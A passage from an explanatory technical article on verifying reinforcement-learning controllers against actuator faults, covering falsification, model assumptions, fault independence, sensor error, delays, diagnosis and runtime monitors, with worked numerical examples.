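An unsuccessful search shows only that the runs it simulated were safe, and the statistical bounds from random campaigns don't apply to it. For example, the language model that did well on the car's speed limit found no violation of four other requirements in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each. Another tool found violations of these requirements in every attempt, after 2 to 45 simulations on average.

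A search that finds no failures tells engineers more if they have first tested the search method on a fault whose failing values they already know. In the one-variable example, a search over λ from 0.3 to 1 should find failures below 0.317. If the method misses them, finding no failures in a real controller means little. Finding none is more encouraging when the method has passed this test, though a real controller may have failures that are harder to find.

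### Checking a verifier's claim

Falsification can also test a proof. Suppose a verifier reports that the one-variable system is safe for ten steps, for every starting value between −1 and 1 and every constant λ between 0.3 and 1. The run that starts at x = 1 with λ = 0.3 ends at 1.63, beyond the limit of 1.5, so the reported result is false.

A run counts as a counterexample only if it satisfies all the assumptions of the claim. A run in which λ changes halfway doesn't contradict a proof for constant faults, and neither does one whose delay between control updates differs from the delay the proof assumes. Someone should also repeat the run in separate software. When the organisers of ARCH-COMP's falsification category first had counterexamples checked independently, the checks uncovered several problems, including configuration errors, according to their 2021 report.

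A false proof can survive this test if its counterexamples are hard to find, like those that Zhou and colleagues hid in SoundnessBench.

Probability bounds need a different check. If MOSAIC gives a bound of 0.05 for a box, a starting state in the box with an exact failure probability of 0.06 refutes it, but a single failing run doesn't. If the bound is zero, any failing run that the fault model allows refutes it.

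## What does a guarantee assume about the real machine?

A proof or probability bound describes a model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the model's assumptions are true. In the NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) warn that a single false assumption can invalidate the whole analysis, so engineers should write all of them down. Their example is a learned controller for an automatic gearbox. Its assumptions include that the car never drives on slopes steeper than 20%, that the engine and gearbox work as expected, and that the sensors are accurate to within 5%. Some assumptions depend on others. For example, a sensor may be that accurate only within a certain temperature range.

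### The plant model

An error in the plant model can combine with a fault to break a guarantee. The worst-case proof for the one-variable plant x′ = 1.2x + λu, with u = −0.5x, covered every λ from 0.5 to 1. Suppose that without control, x actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%. A healthy motor (λ = 1) then multiplies x by 0.8 at each step, so the system stays stable. The weakest motor the proof allows (λ = 0.5) multiplies x by 1.05, so x grows and the guarantee fails on the real machine.

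The loop stays stable with a healthy motor as long as the growth factor is below 1.5, but with the weakest motor the limit is 1.25. A model accurate enough for a healthy machine may therefore be too inaccurate for a faulty one.

Engineers can give the verifier a range of growth factors, such as 1.15 to 1.24, and prove safety for every combination of growth factor and fault. They need measurements to justify that range, preferably including some from a faulty machine, because a fault can introduce effects missing from a model of the healthy machine. If no equations are available, the learning algorithm can build a plant model from its training data, but van Wesel and Goodloe point out that verification then relies on the training environment being representative of the one where the machine will operate.

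### The fault model

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, which did not use a learned controller, shows how hard it can be to choose a fault model. In June 2024, five of its thrusters shut off as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. According to the NASA findings in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, the spacecraft temporarily lost full control of its position and orientation. Troubleshooting restored four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

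A fault model would exclude this event if it allowed only one fault at a time or assumed that a broken thruster never recovers. Some thrusters also lost only part of their force. The Space Review reports that one dropped to 80% of its rated thrust and was back at 98% in a later test.

The root cause of Starliner's thruster failures was still unknown in February 2026, according to Aerospace America. Three thrusters had failed on an earlier uncrewed flight, and NASA's administrator said some diagnoses of the spacecraft's earlier problems had been wrong. A fault probability based on a wrong diagnosis could be wrong by any amount.

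When the cause of a fault is uncertain, a worst-case range is easier to defend than a probability because it doesn't require a fault rate. But the range has to include the fault that occurs. A proof for thrusters that deliver 80% to 100% of their force doesn't cover a thruster that shuts off. Engineers can compare the faults that occur in service with this range and repeat the verification whenever one falls outside it.

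### Independence over time

In Bacci and Parker's experiments, each action sticks with probability 0.2, independently of the others, so seven in a row stick with probability 0.2⁷, or 0.0000128.

Now suppose one random draw at the start decides all seven steps. With probability 0.2 every action sticks, and otherwise none does. Each step still has a 0.2 chance of a sticky action, so measuring the rate per step wouldn't reveal the difference. But the probability of seven in a row is now 0.2, which is 15,625 times higher than if each step were drawn independently.

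How much this matters depends on how many sticky actions the machine can tolerate. The table shows the probability of failure within seven steps, by the minimum number of sticky actions needed to cause it.

| Sticky actions needed for failure | Independent draws | One draw for all steps | Highest possible at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 42% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 47% |
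| 5 | 0.47% | 20% | 28% |
| 7 | 0.0013% | 20% | 20% |

Assuming that sticky actions occur independently overstates the risk, compared with a single draw, if one or two of them are enough to cause failure. If failure takes three or more, the assumption understates the risk, and the error grows quickly as that number rises.

The last column holds whether or not the steps depend on each other, because the average number of sticky actions in seven steps is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 either way. If a run has at least m sticky actions with probability q, the average is at least mq, so q is at most 1.4/m. Engineers who know only the rate per step can use this limit, but it's often too high to be useful.

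Faults in different actuators can also depend on each other. If five thrusters each have an independent 1% chance of shutting off, the chance that all five shut off is one in ten billion. If they share a design flaw that appears under the same conditions, that chance could be as high as 1%.

### Adding the actuator's condition to the state

MOSAIC can't represent an actuator condition that is drawn once for the whole run, because the plant's position and speed don't show whether the draw was "normal" or "sticky". As with intermittent faults, the solution is to add the actuator's condition to the state.

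We can apply this to the example from the explanation of MOSAIC, where a point on a line moves towards zero by 1, or by 2 if the action sticks. The verifier calculates the two-step failure probability for a normal actuator and for a sticky one, then weights the results by 0.8 and 0.2. From x = 0.25, a normal actuator is safe and a sticky one fails on the first move, so the failure probability is 0.2, the same as with independent faults. From x = 0.75, a normal actuator is safe, and so is a sticky one, which moves the point to −1.25 and then back to 0.75. The failure probability is therefore 0, compared with 0.16 for independent faults.

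How much verification work the extra variable adds depends on how the actuator's condition changes. If the condition stays fixed for the whole run, a seven-step run has two possible fault patterns instead of 128, so verification could become easier. If the actuator can break and recover at any step, the verifier may have to analyse each region of the state space under both conditions. For m actuators that each either work or don't, there are 2ᵐ combinations of conditions.

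### Faults that depend on use

A fixed probability per command also can't reflect that the same command may be riskier in one place than in another. *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a function ρ(s, u), the probability that the actuator survives executing command u in state s. In this model, an actuator can fail only when the robot uses it, and a broken one stays broken. The state includes a list of the actuators that still work.

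In their example, a robot can drive on wheels, which are fast on roads, or on tracks, which are slower but more reliable. Its best route crosses a bridge with a minimum speed that the tracks can't reach. A plan that ignores faults uses the wheels all the way. In one run the wheels fail just before the bridge, and the robot has to turn back and take a much longer route. The plan that accounts for faults switches to the tracks before the bridge and saves the wheels for the crossing.

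This example also shows that the policy affects how often faults occur. If engineers measure a fault rate with one policy and then deploy another that uses the same motor more, the measured rate no longer applies.

Baldes and colleagues tested how the larger state affects planning on a grid of 36 cells. With six actuators, each either working or broken, there are 36 × 2⁶ = 2,304 states, and with 12 there are 147,456. A standard planner became impractical beyond six actuators. Another planner handled larger problems by first solving the cases with the fewest working actuators and reusing those results for the others. A verifier could calculate failure probabilities in the same order, but only if faults are permanent. If a broken actuator can recover, as Starliner's thrusters did, the cases depend on each other in both directions.

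Even this model leaves out wear. The function ρ gives the same risk for an actuator's first use and its hundredth if the state and command are the same. If a motor's chance of failing is actually 0.1% on its first push, 0.2% on its second, and so on, it will fail in 19% of 20-push tests. Engineers who assume a constant rate from those tests would predict a 34% chance of failure over 40 pushes, but the actual chance is 56%.

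To model this wear, the verifier can add the number of pushes to the state, which multiplies the number of states by about 40 in this example. Temperature may be the better variable if the motor recovers when it cools. In a method based on boxes, tracking temperature adds a dimension to every box.

### Exact observation of the state

Most of the proofs described so far assume that the policy receives the exact state. In the gearbox example, the engine must not exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute, but a sensor with an error of up to 5% may show 5,700 when the true speed is 6,000. The controller therefore has to treat a reading of 5,700 as the limit.

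Sensor errors also interact with actuator faults. Suppose the policy in the one-variable example receives x + e, where e is an error between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state is

x′ = (1.2 − 0.5λ)x − 0.5λe.

Without the sensor error, x shrinks towards zero for every λ from 0.5 to 1. With the error, x is guaranteed only to end up within about 0.17 of zero when the motor is healthy, and within 0.5, three times as far, when the motor is at its weakest.

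Verifiers can include the sensor error e as a range, as they do the actuator fault λ. The proof then covers every combination of sensor error and actuator fault within those ranges. A broken sensor's error may fall outside its range, so it needs a separate fault model.

### Commands on time

Most simulators pause the plant while the policy chooses a command, but a real machine keeps moving. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, treat delays as faults and measure their effect on a simulated car. They trained a driving policy without delays, then made the traffic keep moving between each observation and the policy's response.

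With no delay, the probability of the car leaving the lane was 0.01%. It rose to 3% with a constant delay of 0.15 seconds, 23% with 0.2 seconds and 54% with 0.3 seconds. The policy normally acts once per second, so a delay of a fifth of that interval made the car unsafe.

The researchers then added simpler, rule-based controllers as backups. A clock starts at the beginning of each decision. If the observation arrives before a time limit, the learned policy chooses the command. Otherwise a backup takes over and must make a minimum number of decisions before it can return control. The researchers describe this switch as a timed automaton, a finite set of states with clocks that control the transitions between them.

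To analyse the switch, they convert the automaton into an MDP by replacing each timing condition with a probability. For example, if delays follow an exponential distribution averaging 0.2 seconds, 61% exceed a limit of 0.1 seconds and 37% exceed 0.2 seconds. The choices in the MDP are the time limit and which of two backups to use. A model checker then finds the combination that comes closest to a set of safety and cost targets.

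The table compares the learned policy alone with the same policy combined with the switch, using settings optimised for an average delay of 0.2 seconds. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. The time to collision was below the listed value in 10% of measurements.

| Average delay | Time to collision, alone | With switch | Lane departure, alone | With switch |
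|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 17.6 s | 17.3 s | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 s | 14.5 s | 23.7 s | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.3 s | 12.7 s | 37.7 s | 28.5% | 35.7% |

At the two longer delays, the switch kept the car much further from the vehicles around it. The median headway, the time gap between cars, also rose at every delay in the table. But the car left its lane more often at every delay, and at 0.1 seconds the switch did more harm than good on both measures in the table. Su and colleagues explain that the backups consider only headway and time to collision.

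Different settings would not have solved this problem, because a switch's safety is limited by that of the controllers it switches between. At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the best combination of settings that the model checker found still had a 16.4% probability of lane departure, higher than the 11.5% for the learned policy alone.

The model checking gives estimates rather than sound bounds, because most of the probabilities in the MDP come from simulations. The estimates were accurate in the same simulator, where the predicted and simulated probabilities of lane departure were both 17.2%. The researchers also changed each of the 20 probabilities by up to 15%, one at a time, and the typical results stayed close to the original ones. This test doesn't cover several errors at once. It also doesn't cover delays that come in bursts, as they might on a congested network, because the MDP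 has no variable for congestion.

### Finding the fault in time

A weak motor may give no direct sign of its fault, unlike a delay, which a clock can measure. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* that a policy treats the results of a faulty action as normal and chooses its next command from the new state. Unless a sensor monitors the actuator itself, the fault has to be inferred from the machine's behaviour.

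Their approach compares the observed states with those a simulator predicts for the same policy. If they differ too much, at least one action has probably failed. A single wrong step is enough to identify the faulty action if the plant and policy are deterministic and the sensors record every state exactly. Diagnosis is harder when the plant behaves randomly, because an unusual result may be due to chance. Missing measurements also make it harder, as do intermittent faults, which may be absent when the diagnosis program checks for them.

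Some faults are invisible until the policy issues a particular command. Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs of seven tasks for testing diagnosis programs, including 3,000 runs of the cart-pole. The faults in these runs replace one command with another. For example, if a cart-pole motor always pushes left, nothing looks wrong until the policy commands a push to the right.

Diagnosis time then becomes part of the safety requirement. The system in the earlier one-variable example can tolerate three steps with a dead motor, so a diagnosis within three steps might seem fast enough.

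Now suppose the machine has a backup motor that can change x by at most 0.15 per step. Without the main motor, x grows by 20% per step, so the backup can bring it back towards zero only if x is below 0.75. After two steps, x is at most 0.72, so the backup has to take over by then. After three steps, x can be 0.86, which is within the safety limit of 1, but the backup can then only slow its growth, and x passes 1 five steps later.

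To verify such a system, engineers need to start from every state the healthy loop can reach and apply the fault for as long as diagnosis and switching could take. They then have to show that the system stays safe throughout and that the backup can recover from every resulting state.

Faster diagnosis usually means more false alarms. Suppose sensor noise gives each step of a healthy machine an independent 1% chance of looking faulty. If one suspicious step triggers the backup, the chance of a false alarm in 200 steps is 87%. Requiring two in a row reduces the chance to about 2% but uses both of the steps available in the example. False alarms can be dangerous too, because they may switch off working actuators or hand control to a worse controller. In Su and colleagues' test with short delays, the car was safer without the switch.

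Engineers also have to decide how detailed the diagnosis must be. Switching to a backup motor only requires identifying which motor is faulty. Compensating for a weak motor by commanding more force also requires estimating how weak it is, which may take longer.

### Policies that keep learning

Each of these guarantees applies to one fixed policy. Van Wesel and Goodloe explain that if a controller keeps learning after deployment, the changes invalidate the earlier verification. This is a particular problem for actuator faults, because adapting to a damaged machine is one of the main reasons to let a controller keep learning.

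The simplest solution is to stop learning before verification and keep the policy fixed. If the controller has to keep learning, van Wesel and Goodloe suggest rechecking only the parts that each update changes. That works for a policy stored as a table, where one update may change only a single entry. But in a neural network, every state uses the same weights, so one update can change commands throughout the state space. MOSAIC needed about half an hour to analyse seven steps of the cart-pole, which is far too long to repeat after every update.

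A monitor can instead check each command while the machine runs and block any that break a rule, such as a downshift in first gear. This is especially useful if the controller sometimes takes random actions to learn. Suppose the gearbox controller picks one of its three actions at random in 1% of decisions. Over 1,000 decisions in first gear, it has about a 96% chance of commanding a downshift at least once, even if its learned policy never would.

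A monitor that checks only commands can miss an actuator fault. If the gearbox is stuck in second gear, the engine may exceed its speed limit even though every command is correct. The monitor therefore has to predict how each command will affect the faulty machine, which requires a plant model and a diagnosis of the fault.

Aviation regulators have begun to write rules for machine learning, but the first ones don't cover reinforcement learning controllers. In 2025, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. It is also extending its technical guidance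 on AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third edition of that guidance for the phase that runs until 2027.
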